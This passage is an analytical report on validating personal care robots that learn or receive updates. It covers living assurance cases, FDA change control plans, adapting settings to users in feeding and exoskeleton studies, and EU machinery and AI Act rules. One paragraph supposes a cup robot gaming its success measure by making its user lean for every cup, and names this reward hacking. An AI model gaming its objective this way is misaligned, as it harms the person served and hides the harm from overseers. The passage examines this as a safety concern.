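If the manufacturer updates the policy but not the safety cage, the proof that the robot stops in time remains valid as long as the cage's assumptions still hold. Gao and colleagues add that the manufacturer must test the new policy together with its monitor, filter and fallback, because an update can make the monitor's calibration inaccurate or work badly with the filter. For example, a monitor that checks for unusual activity inside the network needs recalibrating when the network changes. They also warn that new learned stiffness settings can make a robot unstable even if the structure of its controller stays the same. A robot that helps people stand up would therefore need new contact tests after such an update.

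The cup robot's manufacturer could keep the braking tests but would need new handover tests. It would also need new evidence about scalding tea and misplaced pills, which the cage doesn't cover.

A living assurance case, also called a dynamic assurance case, links each safety claim to its evidence, assumptions and software version. The manufacturer revises it while the robot is in use to keep track of which evidence still applies. The claim that the cup robot stops before touching anyone might depend on a 30 cm braking distance, a reaction time of 0.15 seconds and version 4 of the person detector. If a larger policy slows the shared processor, the manufacturer has to reopen the claim. Reports from homes can also be a reason to reopen a claim, for instance if it was based on two protective stops a day and robots now make 40.

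This is mostly record-keeping. It stops a manufacturer from unknowingly reusing evidence after an assumption has changed, but only if somebody has recorded that the evidence depends on that assumption. Nobody would have recorded a link between learning to pick up cubes and forgetting to move towards a container, so the manufacturer would still have to find that regression by testing.

### Measuring the distance from an approved robot

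*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), from the company Wybe Labs, proposes a broader approval system that combines safety tests of the AI model, independent certification of the whole robot, and permission for one robot to do one type of task at one site. The autonomy a robot is allowed, on a scale from A0 to A5, depends partly on how it learns. A robot with a frozen policy or tested updates can reach A4. One that learns from a whole fleet is limited to A2, which means supervised work, unless each site checks the changes. Under this system, experience in care homes doesn't count as evidence for private households.

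In one of Eide and Holt's examples, a care home robot gains more independence after at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. That record would not show that the true rate is within the limit, because its 95% upper bound is about 1.2 per 100 hours, nearly five times the limit. A robot with weekly updates could never collect 400 hours on one version, because a week has only 168. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as proposals that nobody has validated with data.

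Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC-2*, then set out how to keep such a permission valid, which they call delta management. The evaluator first defines a baseline region B, the range of behaviour, abilities and surroundings for which the robot has approval. While the robot is in use, monitoring estimates its current state S(t) and the distance

Δ(t) = the distance from S(t) to the nearest point of B.

The distance is zero while the robot is inside the region. Eide and Holt acknowledge that nobody can measure it directly as a single number, so the monitor would track indicators such as software versions, task results and sensor data.

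The response depends on what has changed. After a collision or excessive force, the robot switches immediately to a safe state. A severe loss of one ability, such as recognising people, narrows what the robot is permitted to do and requires a new evaluation. If several systems deteriorate quickly at the same time, the robot's permission can be suspended in stages. Milder changes lead to closer monitoring or more human oversight. If the home has changed but the robot has not, the evaluator reviews whether the baseline still suits the home.

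A robot doesn't always have to stop at once when its permission is withdrawn. If it is moving someone from a bed to a wheelchair, it would first bring the person to a supported position and ask a qualified human to take over, just as a robot must lower a person onto a chair instead of freezing. To regain its permission, a robot would first work with a human confirming each important action, then work under full supervision, and then pass an audit. Eide and Holt leave open whether withdrawing permission is itself a safety function that needs a performance level.

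Eide and Holt have not tested any of this on a real or simulated robot, and they call the missing tests the most important gap in their work. They give no false alarm rates or validated thresholds for the monitoring, and don't fully specify how to combine measurements in different units.

Distance from the baseline also does not measure danger. A policy that hands over every cup more slowly might be far from the baseline but harmless, while one that behaves differently only with hot mugs might be dangerous but look almost unchanged. And the monitor would detect a bad update only after the robot had started using it. Still, a baseline that stays fixed between approvals would help reveal ten small losses in a row. So would Eide and Holt's rule that when a confirmed failure leads to a new approval process, that process must include a test for the failure.

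### Agreeing on changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices also want to keep improving products whose safety evidence covers only one version. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise planned changes together with the original device, if the manufacturer describes them in a predetermined change control plan. The FDA set out what it expects in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which it reissued in August 2025.

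A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the intended changes and how they will affect the device. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make changes that follow it without submitting a new application.

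The FDA recommends that the plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify and validate. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. Test data should be independent of training data and generally come from different sites, and the labelling should tell users that updates may change how the device performs. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application, and departing from the plan can lead to legal action, including seizure of the device. The FDA will also consider plans for automatic changes, which it treats as more complex. If changes will differ between patients or clinics, the plan should describe the local conditions that call for them.

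The idea doesn't depend on AI, and the FDA has proposed a similar policy for medical devices in general. But a new difficulty arises when one AI model judges another, as in Robo-COP. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) reports that the FDA's guidance sets no validation thresholds for language models used as judges. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how a manufacturer should evaluate a machine-based supervisor. A robot manufacturer that used a language model to approve updates would have to answer the same question.

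### A change plan for the cup robot

Much of this would also apply to a care robot that isn't a medical device. The cup robot's plan could allow retraining for new cup shapes, as long as the full cup weighs no more than 0.5 kg and the limits on speed and force stay the same. The protocol could require 2,300 handovers, extra tests for dim rooms and people with a weak grip, a regression suite, and a staged release. The impact assessment might list the risk that a wide cup handle hides the user's fingers from the camera.

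Hot drinks and helping someone out of a chair would both be outside the plan because they introduce new hazards, so either change would require new hazard identification. Such a plan would also clarify what ISO 13482 means by hazard identification "for each design". The design could be the whole range of versions the plan allows, so the manufacturer would not have to treat every retrained policy as a new robot.

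Testing is harder to carry over. A model that reads medical scans can process the same stored scans before and after an update. The cup robot's movements change what its camera sees next and how the person reacts, so stored recordings can't replace real handovers. A plan with a few specific changes also suits the cup robot better than a robot like NEO. NEO's maker promises new abilities with every update, and nobody can set a pass mark for a skill the company hasn't chosen yet.

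It is less clear who would approve the plan. The FDA can refuse to authorise a medical device, but ISO only writes standards, and ISO 13482 leaves the manufacturer to judge which risks are acceptable. Eide and Holt propose that the site operator and a named responsible person authorise each robot. That could work in a care home with trained staff, but in a private home the operator may be the older person with poor balance, who is unlikely to be able to assess a regression suite.

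A certification body such as TÜV would suit private homes better. It could approve the plan when it certifies the original robot and later check whether the updates followed it. It could withdraw its certificate after a violation, but it could not seize products as the FDA can. It could still insist that the pass marks be set before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, a manufacturer facing a release deadline might accept 98% when the pass mark was meant to be 99%. Whether an update legally counts as a substantial modification is a separate question under European law.

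## Can a robot that adapts to each user be validated?

A manufacturer can test an update before installing it, but a robot adapts to its user at home, after testing has ended. Whether the original validation still applies depends mainly on what the robot can change.

### Settings, preferences and parameters

The mildest form of adaptation is choosing settings within a tested range. The user, a relative or a simple program might make the cup robot wait 1.5 seconds instead of 1 before it lets go.

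In preference learning, the robot learns which of several tested behaviours suits its user. For example, it might offer a cup from the left, from the right or on a side table, and learn that the user prefers the side table in the evening.

The most far-reaching form of adaptation changes the learned policy's parameters during use, which produces a new policy that nobody has tested. For example, a powered walking aid could retrain part of its network on its user's steps so that it pushes at the right moment for someone with a stiff knee.

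### Testing 15,625 combinations

Suppose users can adjust six handover settings: the robot's speed, its angle of approach, its stopping distance, the height of the cup, the pull needed to release it, and the delay before release. If each setting has five values, there are 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that one combination fails in fewer than 1% of handovers, a tester needs about 300 handovers without a failure. Testing every combination this way would take about 4.7 million handovers. At two minutes per handover, one robot running nonstop would need almost 18 years.

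The manufacturer can avoid nearly all of this work if risk rises steadily with every setting. Number the values of each setting from 1 (safest) to 5 (riskiest). If raising any setting never lowers the risk r, then

r(x₁, …, x₆) ≤ r(5, …, 5)

for every combination. Testing the worst corner, where all six settings are at 5, is then enough, and that takes only 300 handovers.

This shortcut fails when the riskiest value of one setting depends on another. If a light pull releases the cup, a longer delay is safer because it gives the user time to take hold, but if release needs a firm pull, a longer delay is more dangerous because the user keeps pulling and may fall backwards when the cup comes free.

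The manufacturer may still be able to test only the corners, where every setting is at one end of its range. This works if increasing any one setting only raises or only lowers risk, whatever the other five are. The 2⁶ = 64 corners need 19,200 handovers, or 640 hours. But corner tests miss dangers that occur only in the middle of a range. If the cup's height can vary from 40 to 80 cm and the armrest is at 60 cm, the gripper may trap a hand against it only when the cup is at 60 cm.

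The Bureau of Indian Standards text mentions combinatorial testing as a way to check whether test data favour particular situations. Engineers can also use it to choose which combinations of a robot's settings to test. If there are six settings with five possible values each, 25 well-chosen combinations include every possible pair of values, and 125 include every possible set of three. This is a good compromise if dangerous interactions rarely involve more than two or three settings. The manufacturer still has to repeat the tests with different kinds of user, since a combination that suits a steady adult may make someone else fall.

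### A feeding robot in two homes

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that feeds people, gives them drinks and wipes their mouths. Users ask for changes in ordinary language. A language model translates each request into new settings, and a separate check rejects values outside ranges that the researchers chose in advance. For example, speed can be low, medium or high, and one waiting time can be anything from 5 to 100 seconds. The only steps users can add to a task are a pause, a wait for a gesture, or a retreat from positions that the researchers have tested.

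Two people who need help with eating each had three meals with the robot at home. One has multiple sclerosis, and the other has a spinal cord injury and can hardly move their head. On average, the robot succeeded in 89% of attempts to pick up food and 93% of attempts to deliver a bite. Both users felt more independent and more in control of their meals than with their human caregivers. The safeguards included emergency stop buttons and a fork holder that breaks apart under excessive force.

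The researchers intervened 18 times, 15 of them because of hardware or web interface problems. The robot attempted only 76 bite transfers, so even if none caused harm, the 95% upper bound on the chance of harm would be about 4% per bite. Both users were co-authors who already knew the system.

Within two meals, one user in the study had asked for the highest speed, no confirmation screens, the shortest distance to the mouth, silence and the shortest waiting time. Users may therefore quickly choose the worst-case combination of settings, so a manufacturer can't dismiss it as unlikely.

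The same user needed the robot to come closer than its safety limit allowed, so the researchers lowered that limit from 7 cm to 6 cm during the first meal. The change may have been reasonable, but it moved the robot outside the range chosen beforehand. A manufacturer needs a procedure for such requests, because a private home has no researcher to judge them.

A range check also doesn't show whether a permitted change is the one the user wanted. When this user asked to press a button after taking a sip, the language model applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper as well. The system's summary revealed the mistake, but the user needed several more requests to correct it.

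### Exoskeletons tuned to their wearers

Wearable robots offer more evidence about automatic tuning. In *Learning a Speed-adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control Policy Via Sim-to-real Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) train a policy in simulation to decide when to assist the hip. The wearer then compares pairs of assistance strengths, and the system learns which one they prefer. Because the timing is learned in simulation, this search needs far fewer trials on a person.

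*Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) reports that a hip exoskeleton tuned to its wearers' preferences reduced their energy use, heart rate and muscle activity. But a person may also prefer a setting that makes a fall more likely. A wrong choice by the robot is only annoying if every available behaviour is safe for every intended user. When some behaviours are safe only for people who are steady on their feet, the program that chooses among them performs a safety function, and the manufacturer must validate its choices too.

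*Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* (Lakmazaheri, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes tuning an ankle exoskeleton to each of ten healthy adults over 65. Four settings controlled the strength and timing of each push. Over four treadmill sessions, an algorithm tried 96 combinations of these settings on each person, for two minutes each, to find those that let them walk faster with less energy.

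With the tuned assistance, participants walked 8% faster and used energy at a 19% lower rate than when the exoskeleton gave no push. The improvements over walking in normal shoes were smaller and not statistically significant. The final trials didn't include a standard setting, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from personal tuning. On average, the tuned settings were close to a standard setting from earlier research, but they varied considerably between people.

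As safeguards, the study capped the push at 60 newton-metres and gave each person a lower limit based on what they tolerated in the first session. The algorithm could raise this personal limit in steps of 3 newton-metres as the person got used to the device. Participants could skip any combination. Two reported toe discomfort, and one had mild ankle aching and knee pain that passed after a day's rest.

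These limits came from earlier studies, and the evidence that assistance in this range helps people walk came from adults aged 22 to 37. The algorithm rewarded speed and energy savings but not stability, which the researchers say is critical for older people but harder to measure. A manufacturer that copied this method for people with poor balance could produce a robot that makes them walk faster than is safe for them.

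### Learning while the person walks

In *Continual Online Personalization of Exoskeleton Control via Gait Feature-Aware Experience Replay*, Song and Kang (2026) change a neural network's parameters while someone wears the robot. Their hip exoskeleton uses the network to estimate how far through a step the wearer is, and uses that estimate to decide when to push. At every third heel strike, it retrains the last layer of the network on the two most recent walking cycles.

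Song and Kang had nine able-bodied people wear a knee brace and follow a metronome to imitate the uneven walk of some stroke survivors. The participants practised six combinations of speed and slope, then walked on the flat at one speed for five minutes. When they returned to the other combinations, the network had lost some of what it had learned about them. Mixing stored examples from earlier walking into the training reduced the average error in the commanded torque from 1.18 to 0.84 newton-metres. Song and Kang did not measure stability or test stroke survivors. A version for stroke patients would probably be a medical device, which ISO 13482 does not cover.

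The exoskeleton retrained the network about 14 times a minute for each leg, so an hour's walk would produce more than 850 versions per leg. Nobody could revalidate each version, so the manufacturer would have to test the learning process itself. Short tests may not be enough. In ten-minute trials with three people, storing a random sample of past steps worked about as well as storing a deliberately varied one. But when the researchers simulated three hours at one speed by repeating the recordings, the error stayed at 0.86 newton-metres with the varied sample and rose to about 1.3 with the random one.

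The design limits what the learning can do. Most of the network stays frozen, and fixed curves convert its estimate into a push of at most 22 newton-metres. But a push within that limit can still come at the wrong moment. The exoskeleton also relied on a laboratory treadmill to detect heel strikes, so in a home it would need another reliable source of training signals.

### Why TR 5469 restricts learning in use

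ISO/IEC TR 5469 would not allow this kind of learning in most roles. Two notes to its classification table limit AI at usage levels A1 to C to learning offline, during development. AI at level D may also learn online, while in use.

The difference exists because AI at level D cannot affect the safety function. A speech model on its own processor can learn its user's accent without making the protective stop less reliable. Learned navigation, at level C, could start to trigger that stop far more often, at a rate nobody has tested.

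The Bureau of Indian Standards text bases this restriction on the worry that continuous improvement undermines verification and validation, because behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers rigorously tested. If the cup robot increased its release delay by 1% every night, nobody would notice the daily change. After 100 nights, though, the delay would be 2.7 times as long, and a test of the original delay would be little guide to how the robot behaves in the home.

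The restriction is not binding, and it is unclear whether it covers a robot that stores a new setting without retraining its model. It also would not prevent scalds from tea, because a robot could learn at level D to bring hotter and hotter drinks.

### Trying new settings safely

A robot has to try settings to learn which is best, and a bad setting could hurt someone. Safe exploration means keeping the robot within its safety requirements while it tries them. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, these requirements also limit what the robot can learn about unsafe conditions.

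*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) presents a method that starts from settings known to be safe and tries a new one only if it predicts with high probability that the setting will meet every safety constraint. Suppose a walking aid using this method starts with a push of 10 N, and its user must not sway more than 5 cm. It predicts a sway of 2 to 4 cm at 12 N, so it can try 12 N. It predicts 2 to 6 cm at 16 N, so it can't try that yet. If the trial at 12 N goes as expected, the predicted range at 16 N may narrow enough to allow it.

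The researchers tested the method on a small flying robot. People are harder to predict, because someone who copes with 12 N in the morning may not cope with it when tired. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) used a related method to control people's movements through neural stimulation. The paper warns that real applications may not fully satisfy the mathematical assumptions behind the method's guarantee, and that using the method on a completely unexplored problem may lead to more unsafe decisions.

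If a method keeps each robot's whole search safe with 99% probability, about 100 of 10,000 robots could still try an unsafe setting. The robot therefore also needs fixed limits and should change slowly. In *Learning to Assist Different Wearers in Multitasks* (2023), an exoskeleton changed its assistance only at every seventh heel strike to avoid sudden changes that might affect the wearer's balance.

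### Detecting when the person has changed

A well-chosen setting can become wrong over time. The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes between data drift, where the inputs change, and concept drift, where the same inputs come to require a different output. Data drift occurs, for example, when the user starts using a wheelchair and the camera images change. Concept drift occurs when a slow grip, which used to mean that the user was relaxed, comes to mean that their hand is weak.

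A drift detector might compare each week's average time to grasp the cup with the average during validation. It has to distinguish a lasting change from a few bad days, and it can't determine whether the cause is illness, a heavier cup or the robot's own adaptation. Drift is therefore a good reason to have a person check the robot rather than let it retrain itself unsupervised. According to the text, a system that updates itself must also be able to determine when it is safe to do so and detect failed updates.

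### Validating the rule and its limits

A manufacturer can validate the rule a robot uses to adapt and the limits on the results, instead of testing every result. This is similar to approving a plan for updates in advance, except that the robot makes the changes itself.

Suppose d is the release delay in seconds and t is how long the user took to grasp the cup last time. The rule

new delay = d + 0.1(t − d)

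moves the delay a tenth of the way towards the user's time. A separate program keeps the result between 0.5 and 2 seconds. Starting from 1 second, a user who always takes 5 seconds would get delays of 1.4, 1.76 and then 2 seconds, where it would stay. An engineer can prove that the delay never leaves this range, and test handovers throughout it.

The example also shows that limiting the range of the delay is not enough, because three slow handovers to a visitor would move it to its maximum of 2 seconds. If the program also limits the change to 0.05 seconds a day, reaching that maximum takes 20 days. The manufacturer can then test the rule on simulated users who have shaky hands, take turns with a partner or get weaker over a year, and check what delay it settles on.

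This approach seems compatible with ISO 13482. In their own assessment against the standard, Jenamani and colleagues cite a measure in clause 5.12 that restricts the situations in which the robot operates to reduce harm from incorrect actions. FEAST's tested ranges are the closest existing example of validating limits instead of results, but the researchers' change from 7 to 6 cm shows how hard it is to choose limits for people the manufacturer has never met.

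The approach is much weaker for a policy's parameters. Unlike a delay of 2 seconds, a limit on a number inside a neural network has no clear physical meaning, and many small changes can combine into a large change in behaviour. The manufacturer can limit the policy's outputs, such as force and speed, but as with any safety cage, behaviour within those limits can still be harmful.

### When a fixed setting becomes unsafe

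ISO intends personal care robots for users "irrespective of age or capability", so banning adaptation would mean giving the same cautious settings to people whose bodies differ. Jenamani and colleagues interviewed 21 people who need help with eating and collected 46 types of request for changes. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as possible until it was close to their head, while another had a breathing tube in the neck and had to eat slowly, so no single speed would suit both.

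Users' physical abilities can also decline, and one interviewee said the robot might need updating as their disease progressed. The cup robot's user might take hold of a cup within one second when they buy the robot but need two seconds three years later. If the robot lets go after a fixed delay of one second, it will then drop the cup. The policy is still frozen and the test results are still accurate, but the tests no longer cover the person using the robot. Validation concerns the intended use, so freezing the policy is not enough to keep the robot valid.

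This is a strong argument for adjustable settings, but a weaker one for automatic learning. An occupational therapist could visit twice a year and change the delay. In the FEAST study, a therapist who had not helped develop the system adapted it to ten invented scenarios and preferred the adapted version every time, though the researchers had to intervene twice. A change made by a therapist also fits ISO's definition of an operator much better than one the robot makes itself. But someone can get much weaker in the six months between visits. A reasonable compromise would be to have the robot propose changes within the tested range and a person approve them.

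### Who notices a harmful habit?

A robot that adapts can make a user lean out of the armchair every time, when before they did so only occasionally, out of impatience. Suppose the cup robot learns to hand over cups as quickly as possible, and its user leans out to grab one while the robot is still 70 cm away. The robot learns that stopping at 70 cm works, so the user has to lean for every cup. Each handover counts as a success, and the greater distance even makes a collision less likely.

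The robot scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, which AI researchers call reward hacking. The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests having an independent system verify the claimed success. Here, a separate program could measure how far the user leans and not count a handover as successful if the lean exceeds a fixed limit, but this works only if someone anticipated the leaning.

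The user may not notice, because the change is gradual and they get the cup sooner. In the FEAST study, users often forgot which settings they had chosen, even over a few days. The manufacturer may see only that handovers have become faster. A visiting daughter might notice the user leaning, but she wouldn't know that the robot used to come closer.

*Oto-Meal* (2026), which describes an earpiece that tracks eating and drinking, recommends that personalisation remain "visible, correctable, and bounded". A monthly summary could show that the cup robot now stops 20 cm further away than when it was new, and include a button to restore the old distance. The summary should go to someone who can judge whether the change is good for the user, such as a therapist or an informed relative. If no such person is available, the manufacturer has good reason to allow a much narrower range of adaptation.

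## What does European law ask of a machine that learns?

ISO 13482 is voluntary, but anyone who sells a robot in the European Union must obey EU machinery law. The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until 19 January 2027, and *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces it the next day.

When the European Commission prepared the new law, its concerns included software updates, which can change how a machine behaves after the sale, and machine learning, whose risks manufacturers might be unable to assess fully before the sale. A Commission report of February 2020 had already found gaps in product safety law on artificial intelligence and robotics. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) cites that report in its recitals, the numbered opening paragraphs that explain the lawmakers' reasons.

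The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A manufacturer could argue that a cup robot with Wi-Fi is an appliance, like a washing machine. The regulation doesn't define "household appliance", but the second edition of ISO 13482 adds annexes on machinery law, so its drafters evidently expect that law to apply. A cautious manufacturer would also assume that it applies.

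### Which learned parts need an outside assessor?

Manufacturers of most machines check their own products against the law's safety requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE marking. For a few categories, listed in Part A of Annex I, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess such products. This body examines a representative design, the manufacturer's quality system or each machine.

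Two of the six categories in Part A concern learning. One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers systems built into a machine. Both apply only if the component or system has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and uses machine learning to ensure a safety function. With a built-in system, the notified body assesses that system but not the rest of the robot.

The cup robot's learned navigation, grasping and choice of drink therefore fall outside Part A as long as a programmed controller performs the safety functions. This holds even if the policy picks up scalding tea. But a learned person detector that triggers the protective stop ensures a safety function, so it could fall within Part A.

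The law defines a safety function broadly, as any function that serves a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A camera model that only makes the robot slow down a little earlier might qualify, although ISO/IEC TR 5469 would put it at level C, outside the safety functions. A model that recognises pills near a child would qualify if the manufacturer relied on it for protection. This gives manufacturers an awkward incentive to leave out the pill detector, because doing so avoids the notified body. They would still have to address the pills in the risk assessment, but nobody outside the company would check the result before the sale.

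### Does a frozen policy evolve?

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also networks that developed their behaviour during training and no longer change.

The testing company Intertek (2025) supports the broad reading. It argues that the law applies based on what a system can do and how unpredictable it is, regardless of when it learned, and it expressly includes reinforcement learning models frozen before delivery. Intertek sells assessments and would gain customers if this reading prevailed. But the recitals support it to some extent, because they justify outside assessment by the systems' "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity". A frozen person detector depends on data and is just as opaque as one that keeps learning.

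The legal scholar Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, treats self-evolving behaviour as self-learning. Mahler's practical concern is that a robot might learn behaviour that its initial risk assessment didn't cover. A frozen policy can't learn new behaviour, so this account fits the narrow reading. The wording also fits, because if every trained model were self-evolving, the term would add almost nothing to "using machine learning approaches", which follows it in the same sentence.

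The recital exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which does not settle whether a frozen detector is exempt. The detector meets the first condition, since it can no longer learn, but it hardly meets the second, because nobody programmed it to recognise people.

Another argument for the broad reading is that the rule on outside assessment would otherwise apply to almost nothing that manufacturers are likely to sell. It would cover only detectors that retrain themselves in the home, and these would be very hard to justify. The regulation forbids a machine to change its own settings or rules where this could lead to a hazardous situation, and TR 5469 limits AI in safety functions to learning during development. Lawmakers may nevertheless have wanted a strict rule for such a rare and dangerous kind of product.

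The table shows when each reading would require a notified body.

| Learned part of the cup robot | Only learning after delivery counts | Frozen models count too |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen navigation policy with a separate programmed stop | No | No |
| Handover style that adapts within programmed safety limits | No | No |
| Frozen person detector, built in by the robot's manufacturer | No | Yes |
| Frozen person detector, sold separately as a safety component | Yes, unless harmonised standards cover it fully | Yes |
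| Person detector that keeps learning in the home | Yes | Yes |

The fourth row differs from the third because Part B of Annex I separately lists protective devices that detect people. Manufacturers may assess these devices themselves only if they follow European standards that cover all the relevant requirements. The dispute therefore matters most for a robot manufacturer that trains its own detector and builds it into the robot.

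Official guidance had not resolved the question by the middle of 2026. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), draft minutes dated 23 June, records that one of five subgroups drafting a guide to the regulation was working on AI, and that guidance on AI was still pending. The guide will not be binding. Member states pointed out at the same meeting, in a discussion about seat belts, that courts would ultimately follow the legal text.

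The narrow reading fits the wording better, but the broad one is closer to the stated reasons. Until a court decides, the manufacturer of a frozen detector has good reason to use a notified body. An unnecessary assessment takes time and money, but skipping a necessary one would mean that the manufacturer had put every robot on the market unlawfully.

### Limits, records and correction

The safety requirements are in Annex III, and some apply to more robots than the rule on notified bodies does. These cover control systems with self-evolving behaviour that work with varying levels of autonomy, even if the learning has nothing to do with a safety function. A robot that learns how its user likes to take a cup would have to meet them.

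The control system must not let the robot act beyond its "defined task and movement space". For the cup robot, the manufacturer might define the task as fetching cold drinks and the space as the ground floor. The control system would then have to stop the robot from carrying boiling tea or driving onto the stairs. This requirement covers the tea accident, which a limit on speed or force doesn't, but only if the manufacturer defines the task narrowly. A task defined as helping around the house would include handing over hot tea.

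Mahler points out that users often decide what a robot does and where, and that the robot may need a larger space after an update or with a new arm. The permitted tasks therefore have to be adjustable, and Mahler expects future standards to specify how. The definition of NEO's permitted tasks would have to change almost as often as its software.

The manufacturer must also make it possible to correct the machine at all times so that it remains safe, but the regulation doesn't specify how. If the cup robot has learned to hand over cups badly, a button that restores its original handover settings might be enough. A robot that is holding someone up would have to be corrected without dropping them.

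Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year. A detector that processes 72,000 images a day would make about 26 million decisions in that time. The regulation doesn't specify whether the manufacturer has to store the images, the detector's scores or only the moments when the robot stopped. Images would be the most useful for finding out why the robot missed someone, but they would also document a year of a person's private life. The regulation requires the record only to show an authority, on a reasoned request, that the robot complies. Mahler notes that other laws might still require disclosure, for instance in a dispute over compensation.

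Some rules apply whether or not a machine learns. The robot must be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. It must also log each version of its safety software for five years after installation, or about 260 versions if the manufacturer updates that software weekly. These records would help a manufacturer maintain a living assurance case because they show which version was running when something went wrong.

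For user adaptation, the most important rule is the ban on hazardous changes to settings. The ban covers changes by the robot and by operators, "including during the machinery or related product learning phase". It doesn't ban adaptation itself. A release delay that can vary only between 0.5 and 2 seconds seems compatible with the ban if the manufacturer has shown that the whole range is safe. The risk assessment must also cover hazards from any intended evolution of the robot's behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee at the time of sale. This favours validating how the robot adapts and within what limits, which is much harder for a policy that changes its own parameters.

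Annex III also requires such a robot, where relevant, to tell operators what it is going to do and why. The cup robot could announce that it will approach from the left because its user prefers that side. If the path came from a neural network, an accurate explanation may be difficult to give.

### When does an update make someone the manufacturer?

Anyone who carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for the modified machine, including a new conformity assessment. The European Union defines the term by several conditions, all of which must hold:

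- The change takes place after the sale or first use, by physical or digital means.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength.

Suppose a software company sells care homes a new policy that lets the cup robot carry soup. The robot's manufacturer didn't plan for this use, soup can scald, and the robot now needs a temperature sensor connected to its safety controller. If the software company installs the policy, it makes a substantial modification and becomes the manufacturer of the modified robot.

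If the company instead installs a policy that reaches for people's hands more abruptly, the risk also rises. The remedy may be better training data or a lower speed, and neither is a new protective device or a measure for stability, so the change would probably not count as substantial, even if it startled many people. The definition works well for conversions that require a new fence, but it can miss a slight decline in how well a machine judges when to let go.

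The rule is stricter for importers and distributors, who become the manufacturer if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance, even if the modification isn't substantial. Private users are exempt when they modify their own machine for their own use. An older person who installs the soup policy would not become a manufacturer, but it is less clear whether the exemption covers a grandson who installs it for them.

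The condition about planning leaves it unclear whether a manufacturer's own updates can be substantial modifications. Read literally, it would exclude them all, because a manufacturer plans every update it releases. A stricter reading would require the plan to exist when the robot goes on sale. A recital supports this reading by requiring the risk assessment to address software updates that the manufacturer foresees at that time. Retraining for new cup shapes would then be a planned change if the manufacturer had assessed it beforehand, but a general promise of new skills would probably not be enough.

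A manufacturer is still responsible for updates that don't count as substantial. If it has reason to believe that a robot it sold no longer complies, it must immediately correct, withdraw or recall the robot, and inform the authorities if there is a danger. This duty begins when there is reason to suspect a problem, so it doesn't determine how many handovers to test before releasing the update.

### The AI Act after the 2026 amendments

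The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. When Mahler wrote in 2024, learned safety functions in machinery were due to fall under both the Act's requirements for high-risk AI and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, ended that arrangement. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the change was a late amendment that was disputed for a long time.

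Only the AI Act's classification rule, an article on testing in real conditions and some final provisions now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery. The Commission must instead add requirements on high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on, for example, data, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents, and apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that manufacturers will not, in principle, need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

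The dispute about frozen models also affects how the AI Act applies. Mahler explains that AI in a machine's safety component is high-risk under this part of the Act only if machinery law requires a third-party assessment. If a built-in frozen detector doesn't need assessment by a notified body, the new AI requirements probably wouldn't apply to it either.

The amendments also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI meant solely for user assistance, convenience or automation does not fulfil a safety function, so the definition appears to exclude a learned policy that only fetches cups. But it still includes components whose failure endangers people's health or safety. A policy that lifts someone out of a chair could therefore be a safety component, even if its purpose is assistance.

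Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the change leaves safeguards unsettled until August 2028. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and doesn't brake, with no record of why. The same could happen with a cup robot. Their criticism is partly right, because the detailed rules on training data and incident reports don't yet apply to machinery. But the Machinery Regulation's rules start in January 2027, including the one-year record for self-evolving safety systems. The amendments also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other products to the same date in 2028, so machinery will fall behind those products only if the Commission misses its deadline.

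The AI Act handled changes planned in advance more clearly than the Machinery Regulation does. Under its Article 43, changes to a high-risk system that keeps learning after the sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the first conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. This resembles the American change control plan. Article 43 no longer applies to machinery, and the Commission is not required to carry it over. The Machinery Regulation's exception for changes "foreseen or planned" by the manufacturer may have a similar effect, but it doesn't state when the plan must exist or what it must contain. The Commission could add some of this detail when it carries over the AI Act's rules on technical documentation.

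### What is a standard worth where it is silent?

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that the product meets the legal requirements unless they can show otherwise.

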